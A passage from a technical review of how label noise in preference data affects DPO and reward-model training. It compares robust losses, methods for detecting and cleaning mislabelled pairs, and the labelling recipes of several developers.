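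Cho and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with up to 30% of the labels flipped, and compared the results with plain DPO trained on the unflipped data. With 30% flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of the comparisons, ROPO 56.9%, RE-PO 38.8%, Dr. DPO 33.8% and rDPO 26.9%. The test had only 80 prompts, so each figure could be off by about 11 points. The rDPO result should be read with extra caution because the paper credits that baseline to Park and colleagues, who are known for a length-regularised method with almost the same name.

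### Plain DPO on the original labels

A robust loss is a poor default if it makes a model worse when the labels are mostly right. The table gives win rates from tests in which no extra labels were flipped. Each row has its own judge and opponent, so only figures within a row are comparable. The last two rows come from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimated probability that one response is better and trains against the least favourable probability near that estimate.

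| Model and training data | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | The paper's own method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback prompts (Cao and colleagues) | 40.8 | 41.3 | 37.3 | not tested | 44.1 (RE-PO) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback (Cho and colleagues) | 50, by definition | 46.3 | 48.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 (PLC-DPO) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 65.4 | 63.1 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 74.3 (UDPO) |
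| Phi-3-mini, UltraFeedback (Kim and colleagues) | 43.8 | not tested | not tested | 44.9 | 43.2 (DPO-PRO) |
| Llama-3-8B, reward functions for a health programme (Kim and colleagues) | 55.0 | not tested | not tested | 40.0 | 35.3 (DPO-PRO) |

In the last comparison, models wrote formulas that decide which women in a maternal health programme should get phone calls. Plain DPO won by a wide margin on clean data. With 30% of the preferences switched, the order reversed, and DPO-PRO scored 63.9%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and plain DPO 45.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute DPO-PRO's advantage to its cautious, narrower readings of ambiguous requests. The same caution may have lowered its score on clean data. At the setting used here, DPO-PRO trains the model towards a margin of zero when people split 60/40 on a pair.

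They also report that DPO-PRO beats both alternatives on UltraFeedback when 60% of the preferences are switched. At that rate most of the labels are wrong, so a method can score well simply by learning less from them.

The proposed method beats plain DPO in the first three rows, but other researchers have not always reproduced such gains. RE-PO improved on plain DPO in all the DPO tests by Cao and colleagues. In their MultiPref test, it estimated a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators and raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. But in the Qwen2.5-7B test by Cho and colleagues, RE-PO won only 42.6% of comparisons with plain DPO. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, some with added noise, it averaged 49.2%, compared with 60.5% for PLC-DPO and 46.7% for ROPO, whose worst result was 12.7%.

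Tuning may explain part of the discrepancy. RE-PO's largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral-7B, came with the best of several settings for the starting reliability and how fast it changes. The other settings gave between 30.1% and 33.4%. Cho and colleagues used the same recipe for every dataset.

The results also depend on the judge. PLC-DPO's 61.4% win rate comes from an open reward model's judgments. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 comparisons of the same kind, PLC-DPO won 56.8% and ROPO won 56.5%.

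### Where the noise rate comes from

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows ε, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. If the held-out labels are noisy too, neither loss nor accuracy is a good basis for the comparison. The ordinary loss on noisy labels is lowest at the shrunken margins that plain DPO learns, so it would select ε = 0. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so it hardly changes with ε. Win rates can distinguish between values of ε, but they require a judge, whose errors may resemble those in the training labels.

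The training labels can't determine the flip rate either. If 74% of the labels favour response A, the true preference may be 90% with 20% of labels flipped at random, or 74% with none flipped. The labels do put an upper limit on a uniform flip rate. If annotators agree 95% of the time on some recognisable group of pairs, the rate can't exceed 5%.

Estimates of ε for the same dataset can differ enough to change the correction substantially. Estimates for HH-RLHF include 25% from relabelling and 39% from Pan and colleagues' automated check. rDPO's weights are 1.5 and −0.5 at 25%, and 2.8 and −1.8 at 39%. For this loss, overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, rDPO has no finite target margin for any pair on which annotators would agree at least 87.5% of the time, even with unlimited data.

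Wang, Liu and colleagues claim that their losses avoid this problem because they still give the right answer when ε is set too high. Their proof assumes that every pair has a certain answer, which makes an infinite margin correct. If people split 60/40 on a pair and nobody makes a mistake, UDPO with ε set to 0.4 treats all the minority labels as flipped and pushes the model towards complete certainty that the majority is right.

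Letting ε vary between examples makes the ambiguity worse. If annotators choose the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, they may mildly prefer brevity, or they may strongly prefer it, choosing the shorter answer 90% of the time when they make no error, but make errors on 37.5% of such pairs. Both explanations predict the same labels. A classifier for ε(x) can distinguish between them only with outside information, such as some clean labels or knowledge of which features affect errors but not quality.

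### When a correct label looks like an error

Methods that estimate reliability during training depend on the model's current preferences. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability, but only if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that the method could assign high confidence to wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

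The same can happen to an otherwise good model on a rare kind of pair. For example, a model that has learned from other data to favour long, compliant answers might give a margin of −4 to the request for a singer's address, where the refusal is correctly marked as chosen. Plain DPO would push to correct this with a strength of 0.98, but RE-PO, with an estimated reliability of 80%, would push with a strength of only 0.05. PLC-DPO could push the wrong way. The labels that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorise included refusals and short answers, so this risk partly affects safety data.

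Cho and colleagues measured how well the weight on the flipped state identifies labels they had reversed. With 20% of labels reversed, a randomly chosen reversed pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unreversed one 73% of the time. If the weights in both groups followed normal curves of equal width, about 42% of the pairs in the top fifth by weight would be reversed. Some of the others would have natural labeling errors, but many would be labeled correctly. The researchers warn against treating these weights as an audit of the data.

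Experiments with PLC-DPO suggest that reversing labels helps on average. Removing the flipped state lowered the method's average win rate over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, and removing the initial period of plain DPO and the confidence threshold lowered it to 48.9%. Removing the tied state lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points. The tied state's weight hardly varied with real disagreement, averaging 8% on MultiPref pairs whose annotators agreed and 10% on pairs that most of them called a tie.

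### Why synthetic flips flatter these methods

Nearly all the large gains come from experiments that reverse labels uniformly at random. These flips match the assumption behind rDPO, the symmetric losses and UDPO, and the experimenter can set ε to the rate of added flips. Random flips are also easier to detect than most human mistakes, because they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, and a reversed label on an obvious pair stands out. People err more often when the two responses are nearly equal. If the model favours the other response in such a pair by only 0.3, RE-PO with a reliability of 80% still gives the wrong label a 75% chance of being right, so the mistake has almost its full effect.

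Errors that follow a pattern are even harder to handle, as Dr. DPO showed by failing when label flips depended on length. The prompt-consistency check by Qu and colleagues would not catch a learned length bias, since a model that always prefers the shorter answer will still prefer it after the prompt is translated.

A higher win rate doesn't prove that a method has identified the wrong labels. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the weighting network in PACMR-DPO gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, yet the model won more than twice as many comparisons as it lost. Qu and colleagues also trained the network on a small set of clean labels instead of the consistency check, and this version did better in only one of the six settings. They suggest that the clean set may not have represented the full range of pairs.

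## Finding, removing and relabelling suspect examples

A developer can also look for wrong labels before training, and delete the suspect examples or change their labels. Preferences have no answer key, so every detection method compares the recorded label with a second opinion, which may come from reward models, an AI judge, the labels of similar examples or a small set of trusted labels. None of these methods can find a wrong label if the second opinion is wrong in the same way.

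### Reward margins, votes and AI judges

Wang and colleagues looked for suspect labels in HH-RLHF by averaging the margins of their ten reward models, each trained on that dataset in a different order. A negative average marks a label as suspect. They sorted the pairs by average margin, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The models trained on the other six groups all learned useful preferences. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups improved the models trained on them.

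This doesn't prove that those labels were wrong, because pairs chosen for contradicting the dataset's general pattern would teach a model the opposite pattern even if every label were correct. GPT-4's check of the validation set is better evidence, because it contradicted more than 80% of the labels with the lowest margins.

Policies trained with the improved reward models gave clearly less harmful responses in GPT-4-turbo's evaluations, though their helpfulness improved less. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of their method, and the one that changed only the loss and corrected no labels also improved harmlessness. Label correction may therefore explain only part of the gain. The method also can't detect a bias present throughout the dataset, because the ten models learn it too.

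Public reward models trained on other data provide a more independent check on the labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, use six of them and treat a pair as suspect if at least four score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A stricter version requires all six. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) similarly checks open DPO datasets with an independent reward model, whose scores contradict a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories.

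An AI judge can do the same job by scoring both responses, and its confidence helps to set the cut-off. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) averaged the probabilities from four language models, with four prompts each, to check labels that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Two experts then reviewed every test-sample label that the average contradicted. Between 6% and 21% of the labels in the four samples were wrong. When the judges were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two thirds of the time.

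### Comparing an example with similar ones

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, estimate the error rate of safety labels without needing any clean labels. They turn each text into an embedding and assume that it has the same true label as its nearest neighbours. Neighbours' labels then disagree only because of errors, so the earlier formula for two annotators, 2ε(1 − ε), also applies to two neighbours. If 18% of pairs of neighbours disagree, the error rate is 10%. Annotators may mislabel safe texts more often than unsafe ones, so Zhu and colleagues also count how often three neighbours agree. This gives them enough equations to estimate both error rates and the true share of unsafe texts.

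These estimates determine how many texts the method selects. If an estimated 12% of the 10,000 texts labelled safe are unsafe, it selects the 1,200 whose labels disagree most with their neighbours' labels. The method can fail because it assumes that neighbours have the same correct label. A refusal to explain how to hack a shop and a set of instructions for doing so may have similar embeddings but different correct labels. If the correct labels differ for 18% of neighbouring pairs, the formula gives an error rate of 10% even when every label in the dataset is correct.

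Zhu and colleagues corrected an average of 6.16% of the labels in 11 datasets. Seven of the datasets used the same collection of online comments with different labels, such as "insult" and "threat". The highest figure, 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data, comes mostly from how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. They split each pair into two conversations and labelled one harmless and the other harmful, although both could be harmful. When they kept the pairs whole, their method found errors in 5.4% of them. Using that figure would lower the average to about 5.3%.

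They then trained classifiers on the original labels and on the corrected labels. The table shows accuracy on test data with the same kind of labels as the training data, and on "consensus" data, the test examples whose original and corrected labels agree.

| Accuracy with original / corrected training labels | Same kind of labels | Consensus labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails (BERT) | 88.4% / 92.1% | 91.6% / 92.1% |
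| PKU-SafeRLHF (BERT) | 86.0% / 91.4% | 90.2% / 91.3% |
| Anthropic red-teaming (BERT) | 79.3% / 82.1% | 82.1% / 82.9% |
| Anthropic harmlessness, whole pairs (Llama 2) | 63.7% / 70.3% | 70.2% / 72.2% |

The larger gains in the middle column are misleading, because the two classifiers in each row were scored on different tests, and correction by neighbours makes labels easier to predict. On the consensus labels, the gains are only 0.4 to 2.1 points, though that test may understate the benefit because it leaves out every disputed example. Stronger support comes from a human check, in which annotators relabelled the disputed cases among 2,000 comments, half of which the method had marked as errors. On these labels, correction raised BERT's F1 score for detecting toxic comments from 47.3 to 53.9 and GPT-2's from 41.3 to 55.2.

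Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, use neighbours as in-context examples. A language model predicts which of two responses the annotator chose, first without an example and then with one similar labelled pair. They repeat this for the 15 nearest neighbours and measure how much the examples change the probability of the recorded label. They treat pairs with unusually large changes in either direction as suspect. A large fall means that the labels of similar pairs favour the opposite choice, while a large rise means that the model gave the recorded label a low probability without examples. An AI judge then compares each suspect pair with the neighbour that contradicts it most.

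The method finds errors more often than random selection does, but most of the examples it selects are not errors. In HelpSteer2, the judge confirmed contradictory ratings in 18 of 70 suspect cases and in 4 of 70 random controls. On HH-RLHF, confirmed errors were 2.2 times as common among suspect pairs as among random ones. Retraining after flipping or deleting suspect pairs raised accuracy on HH-RLHF by only 0.5 to 0.6 points overall, and by 3.1 to 3.5 points on test pairs whose labels the researchers had corrected.

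### Influence on a trusted set

A small set of trusted labels allows a different test, which is whether a training pair makes the model worse on them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate this without retraining:

influence = −(gradient of the trusted set's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the pair's loss)

H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on the trusted set, so the pair is suspect. Inverting H exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate the inverse and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

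Unlike the average margin, influence scores can detect a bias that runs through the whole dataset, as long as the trusted set doesn't share it. Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of 15,000 HH-RLHF labels to favour longer responses, and used a trusted set whose chosen responses were short and helpful. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. For flips that favoured sycophantic responses, the figure was 71%. At the same false alarm rate, influence scores detected 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o did, and 14.8 points more of the sycophancy flips. Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from HelpSteer2, the figure for length flips fell from 80% to 62%.

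They also applied the method to the original labels. People who checked the 100 most suspect pairs judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 mislabelled. The trusted set was designed to expose a bias towards long answers and contained only short chosen responses. This may have introduced the opposite bias, causing the method to select some of the 38 correct labels merely because a longer answer won.

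There is less evidence that removing such pairs helps. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed the most harmful 10% of about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. The reward model's accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which is about one standard error with 1,000 test pairs.

| Method | What it needs | When a pair is suspect | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
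| Average margin | Eight reward models trained on the dataset | Margin in the lowest 10 to 40% | Under 16 hours on four H200 GPUs |
| Votes | Six public reward models | At least four, or all six, prefer the rejected response | Under 6 hours on four H200 GPUs |
| AI judge | GPT-4o | The rejected response scores higher | $350 |
| Similar pairs (Song and colleagues) | An embedding model, a language model and an AI judge | Neighbours change the prediction unusually much | 9.7 hours on one A100 GPU, plus the judge |
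| Influence (Min and colleagues) | A trained reward model and 50 or more trusted pairs | Influence above a chosen threshold | 11 hours per 100,000 pairs |

The first four costs are for HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, and the first three come from Yeh and Li.

### When to remove a label and when to flip it

The right treatment depends on q, the share of suspect labels that really are wrong. Suppose a model averages over n ordinary pairs and a much smaller number, m, of suspect ones. Let L be the lead of correct over wrong labels among the ordinary pairs, and δ the lead among the suspect pairs. The strength of the combined signal relative to its random variation is proportional to:

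(nL + mδ) / √(n + m)

Including the suspect pairs raises this ratio only if δ is greater than L/2. The lead δ is 1 − 2q if the developer keeps the labels and 2q − 1 if they flip them. If 90% of the ordinary labels are correct, L is 0.8. The developer then does best to keep the suspect labels if fewer than 30% of them are wrong, flip them if more than 70% are wrong, and remove the pairs if the error rate is in between.

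Many detectors fall in that middle range. Flipping the 100 most suspect pairs in the study by Min and colleagues would give 47 correct labels and 38 wrong ones, a lead of only 9 pairs in 100. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that people agreed with 57 to 61% of the flips that two earlier reward models, used separately or together, would have made. In both cases, removing the suspect pairs is better than flipping them.

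Flipping suspect labels works when detection is more precise. For the datasets that Nahum and colleagues studied, the calculation suggests flipping when at least roughly 65 to 72% of the suspect labels are wrong. When they retrained classifiers, flipping beat removal at high confidence, where over two thirds of the suspect labels were wrong. Flipping or removing the same number of random examples didn't help. In HH-RLHF, enough of the examples with the lowest margins are also mislabelled to justify flipping, if GPT-4's judgements are right.

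The calculation assumes that every preference pair has a right order, but many don't. Yeh and Li read 50 suspect and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request to describe products without any information about them. Flipping such a pair replaces one arbitrary label with another. When both responses are harmful, the chosen response is still harmful after flipping. Flipping also affects supervised fine-tuning, because in Yeh and Li's experiments the model is trained to imitate the chosen responses before DPO begins.

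### Results from PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Besides reward margins, votes and an AI judge, it includes methods that don't look for wrong labels directly. Two keep 6,000 prompts chosen for complexity or diversity. Three use instruction-following difficulty (IFD), the perplexity of a response given its prompt divided by its perplexity without the prompt. One of these removes pairs whose chosen response has an extreme IFD, and the other two remove or flip the pairs where the chosen response's IFD is lowest relative to the rejected one's.

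The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to Llama-3-8B's responses after SFT and DPO. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for removing the suspect pairs and the second is for flipping them.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
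| Average margin | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Difference in IFD | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| IFD of the chosen response | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
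| Diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs that a majority voted against was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. Two of the four exceptions involved unanimous votes, which are probably the most precise.

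The gains from majority voting with removal were large on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The latter two may have fewer errors to fix, since Pan and colleagues estimate that about 6% of UltraFeedback's labels are wrong, and HelpSteer2's creators had already discarded inconsistent ratings. But Pan and colleagues put PKU-SafeRLHF's error rate even lower, at 1.4%, so reversed labels probably don't explain its large gain. Yeh and Li offer another explanation, based on pairs they read from Anthropic-HH. When both responses are harmful, reward models tend to split their votes, so voting is more likely to remove such pairs. If the same happens in PKU-SafeRLHF, where most chosen responses are unsafe, voting removes many correctly ordered pairs that still teach unsafe behaviour.

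Some of the benefit may come from better prompts or a smaller dataset rather than better labels. On Anthropic-HH, keeping only 6,000 diverse prompts raised the score from 6.00 to 6.77 without checking any preferences. PrefCleanBench has no control that removes the same number of pairs at random, so it can't separate these effects. It also doesn't repeat training runs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models voted against nearly halved the score, but removing every pair that a majority voted against raised it by a third. PrefCleanBench doesn't explain this reversal.

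Yeh and Li recommend removing 20 to 30% of the data when a method needs a fixed cut-off. They tested four cut-offs for two methods on each dataset. When GPT-4o was the judge, the best cut-off was in the recommended range for five of the eight combinations of method and dataset. By average score, the best cut-off was in that range for only three combinations, and was 10% for four. On UltraFeedback, removing more pairs with low margins steadily lowered the score, from 3.99 at 10% to 3.73 at 40%, so the method was deleting useful examples.

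Majority voting with removal also worked with other training losses. Across eight losses and four datasets, it raised Llama-3-8B's score in 30 of 32 cases. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2, where the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31, and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it fell from 3.83 to 3.37. With rDPO, which already corrects for randomly flipped labels, cleaning Anthropic-HH raised the score from 4.24 to 5.39. Cleaning can therefore still help when the loss is robust, although plain DPO on the uncleaned data scored higher than rDPO did with or without cleaning.

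Results for other models depended on the dataset. All five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, improved on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three improved on UltraFeedback and only two on HelpSteer2, one of those two by just 0.004.

### Whether cleaning only increases agreement between models

PrefCleanBench removes pairs that reward models rate poorly, then uses another reward model to score the result. If these models all favour a certain style, cleaning could raise the score without making responses better. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in evaluation. With more training, their preference models were less influenced by style, which lowered the models' results on tests that favour certain styles.

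Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and majority voting with removal still scored highest in most cases. This evidence is only partly independent because one of the two new models is from the same QRM series as one of the six used for voting. Even so, that new model scored the uncleaned version highest on UltraFeedback.

Another check used a different kind of judge, GPT-4o, to compare responses from models trained on each cleaned version of the data with those from the model trained on the uncleaned version, on 200 prompts. On Anthropic-HH, majority voting with removal won or tied 70.5% of the comparisons, but selecting complex prompts did slightly better, at 76%. The reward model had rated voting clearly higher, as would be expected if it scored responses in much the same way as the voters. On HelpSteer2, however, voting also did better than selecting complex prompts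 under GPT-4o, at 75% against 55%. Agreement with the evaluator isn't enough on its own to produce a good result, since GPT-4o was also the AI judge used for cleaning, yet removing the pairs it disagreed with gave a win-or-tie rate of only 49% on Anthropic-HH.

A win-or-tie rate above 50% doesn't show improvement, because ties count as successes. If 30% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models each score 65%. This may explain why CPO on HelpSteer2 had a win-or-tie rate of 70.5% after cleaning even though its average score fell sharply.

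People would be the best judges, but Yeh and Li used them only to check GPT-4o's reliability on 50 examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used people to test the labels more directly. They agreed with 69 to 72% of the labels that the two earlier reward models would have kept, and with 57 to 61% of the flips the models would have made. The models' scores therefore reflect something that people also value, but about two in five of the flips would have gone against human judgement. Combining the two models didn't help, which suggests that they make many of the same mistakes.

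Errors in test labels can hide a real improvement. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained without label correction scored highest on the original validation set but were less stable on the versions GPT-4 had checked. Song and colleagues found that aligned models disagreed with 73 to 83% of the HH-RLHF test labels that an AI judge had confirmed as wrong.

### Hard cases and minority views

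Filters tend to remove unusual labels, whether or not they are wrong. Suppose 500 pairs in a dataset come from a group of users who disagree with the majority on 300 of them. Reward models trained mostly on the majority's choices predict the opposite preference for those 300 pairs, so the developer deletes them. The group's remaining 200 pairs all match the majority's preferences, so the dataset looks more consistent but no longer shows that the group disagreed.

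*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the opposite rule to train reward models for cultural minorities. It keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's label, because these show what is distinctive about the group. This leaves a third to a half of the data, and the paper reports data efficiency of 170 to 280%. Pairs that a majority vote would remove as errors can therefore be the most useful ones for training a minority's reward model. But the rule also keeps the group's labelling mistakes, so it needs careful annotators.

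Yeh and Li acknowledge that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. They can't say how many correct labels each method deletes, because their datasets have no verified labels. Cleaning may also remove hard but correct examples. Some of the labels that reward models had to memorise involved refusals and very short answers, so a committee that favours long, compliant responses would probably vote against some of them.

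Song and colleagues protect rare prompts by keeping any pair that is among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other pair. This protects unusual topics but not minority views on popular questions, because those have many neighbours.

A developer can measure both risks by having people check about 100 suspect pairs from each important group of annotators or type of prompt. This gives an estimate of the share of wrong labels to within about ten percentage points, which is often enough to decide whether to keep the pairs, remove them or flip their labels. The checkers should include members of the annotator group concerned, or they may repeat the majority's judgement.

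## How developers collect labels and arrange training

Developers who publish their methods usually combine several of these remedies. They carefully collect a small part of the data and have models relabel or filter the rest. Their reports give weaker evidence than controlled experiments, because they mostly describe what a company did for one model and rarely show what would have happened otherwise.

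### Cohere's two-stage recipe

In *Command A*, Cohere describes training a reward model in two stages for its 111-billion-parameter business model.

| | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference pairs | About 4 million of lower quality | About 350,000 of high quality |
| Source of the labels | A group of reward models, which relabelled the pairs | Strength of human preferences, groups of models, or fixed values for the most trusted pairs |
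| Peak learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |

Cohere chose this arrangement because its reward models memorised heavily, and their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. The first stage therefore lasts one epoch. Putting the better pairs last probably helps because no noisier data comes afterwards to undo what the model learned from them.

Both stages use soft labels, as in cDPO, but each pair has its own target probability instead of one noise rate for the whole dataset. Cohere sets the target to 0.999 for its most trusted pairs, which gives a target margin of 6.9, and to 0.5 for trusted ties, which gives a margin of zero. Ties are useful here because a model trained without them can separate two equally good answers by their length, and a target margin of zero penalises this.

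When the reward models' label for a pair contradicts the human one, Cohere moves the pair to the first stage, which uses the reward models' labels. This limits the harm from a mistaken annotator without discarding the example. But if the reward models score short refusals too low, their labels will replace some correct human ones.

The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, which shows that the whole recipe can produce a good model. But Cohere reports no comparison with single-stage training, hard labels or a dataset without ties, and doesn't say how far performance fell on the second epoch.

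Cohere handles errors differently depending on how it will use the data. For mathematics, it found that preference training needed strict checks on whether solutions were correct, because a mistake can swap the preferred and rejected answers, but that SFT didn't. For general instructions, annotators rate two responses and rewrite the better one if it doesn't get the top rating. SFT then uses the rewrites, so the model isn't trained to imitate an answer that was only better than a poor alternative.

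### Combining human and AI labels

Skywork AI divided the work between people and models on a larger scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million.

The developers began with about a million pairs and processed them in eight rounds. A language model wrote a guideline for judging each pair, and people used these guidelines to label a small set. The labellers had to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. AI judges labelled further pairs after seeing similar ones that people had labelled. In each round, the developers tested a reward model on the human-labelled set. They then retrieved eight similar new pairs for each pair the model ranked wrongly, but only one for a pair it ranked correctly with 90% confidence.

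Models processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. One filter kept a pair's label if the reward model agreed with it, and AI judges decided the other cases. This saves a lot of work, but the filter misses any wrong label that the reward model agrees with. A second filter reduces that risk by using a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

Skywork published comparisons for several of these choices. The table shows how much reward models' average benchmark scores improved when the developers added pairs that people had labelled under different conditions.

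| What annotators had | Gain over a starting score of 71.0 |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written guidelines and other notes | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and AI tools | 3.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on these subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance. The full protocol's gain is less likely to be chance, although it comes from the first round only. A separate experiment in the same paper found that human curation added 2.3 points. Filtering by AI judges without human examples added just 0.1. These results suggest that a human label is much more useful when the annotator can check the answer.

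In Skywork's experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, but adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the best model's average from 85.8% to 88.6%. In PrefCleanBench, flipping labels usually did worse than removing the pairs. Skywork's checks may have been precise enough for flipping to work because they drew on human-verified examples.

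Other developers now build on such reward models and datasets. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, collects no new human labels. It takes prompts from HH-RLHF without the dataset's labels and uses an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model to score the policy's responses. The policy therefore doesn't learn directly from reversed pairs in HH-RLHF, but it can pick up any bias in the Skywork model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses preference data that NVIDIA assembled for an earlier model, so the same labelling errors can affect several models.

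### Several annotators per pair

Suppose three people judge the same pair and each errs independently 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If three people each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, using their majority label cuts the error rate to about 10% but triples the cost of labelling. For close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, so the majority label carries as much information as (0.792/0.6)², or about 1.7, single labels. A developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs would therefore learn more by having one person label each of three pairs. Repeated annotation is more useful for test sets, rare safety questions, and trusted examples used to check other labels.

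The 10.4% figure also depends on annotators making errors independently. Suppose a misleading feature causes every annotator to err on 10% of pairs, and annotators err independently on 11.1% of the rest. Each annotator is still wrong 20% of the time, but a majority of three is now wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding more annotators can't bring that below 10%. Voting increases the error rate on any kind of pair that most annotators get wrong. If each annotator errs independently on 60% of such pairs, a majority of three errs on 65%.

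NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset shows that a bias toward long responses can persist despite high agreement among annotators. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on its English pairs and another on its multilingual pairs, then tested both on RM-Bench. When both responses were short, each model chose the better one about 85% of the time. When the worse response was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%. Yet annotators had agreed slightly more on the English pairs. The two sets differed in prompts, languages and annotation company, so the cause of the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

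The English model nevertheless trained the better policy, which scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The policy trained with the multilingual model scored 69.8. An AI judge gave these scores, and AI judges, too, often favour long answers.

### What to do with ties

NVIDIA forbids ties when it collects preference labels, to make annotators choose between the responses and look closely at small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged each pair, using six options that ranged from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. They could also reject both responses as invalid.

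Ties reappeared when the researchers averaged the three closest ratings for each pair. The average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs, and the researchers left those pairs out of training. Saravanan and colleagues recommend repeating questions and allowing "no preference" as an answer. The procedure does neither, so it can't distinguish true ties from firm disagreements.

Keeping only the ratings closest to each other can also hide disagreement. If five people rate a pair −2, −2, 1, 1 and 1, the procedure keeps the three 1s. The raters then appear to agree unanimously on a slight preference, although two of the five favoured the other response more strongly.

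Developers also have to choose how reward models handle ties. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trains a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, votes by users of the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and synthetic safety examples. The model writes out its reasoning, then scores two responses from 1 to 5 and ranks them on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the two scores are equal, NVIDIA uses the ranking, s, to break the tie, adding 3.5 − s to the first score and subtracting it from the second.

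If two responses both score 4 and the ranking between them is 2, they end up with scores of 5.5 and 2.5. That gap is wider than the one between a response that scores 4 and one that scores 3. Because the ranking scale has no midpoint, two equally good refusals can't remain tied. NVIDIA limits position bias by judging each response once as the first response shown and once as the second, which should also cancel some of these arbitrary gaps. Cohere instead preserves ties by giving them a target of 0.5, but neither company describes a test comparing the two approaches.

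### Strength ratings, written reasons and response times

A strength rating can reduce the influence of unreliable labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the researchers multiplied the ordinary loss on each pair by its strength:

loss = −s · log σ(m), with s = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"

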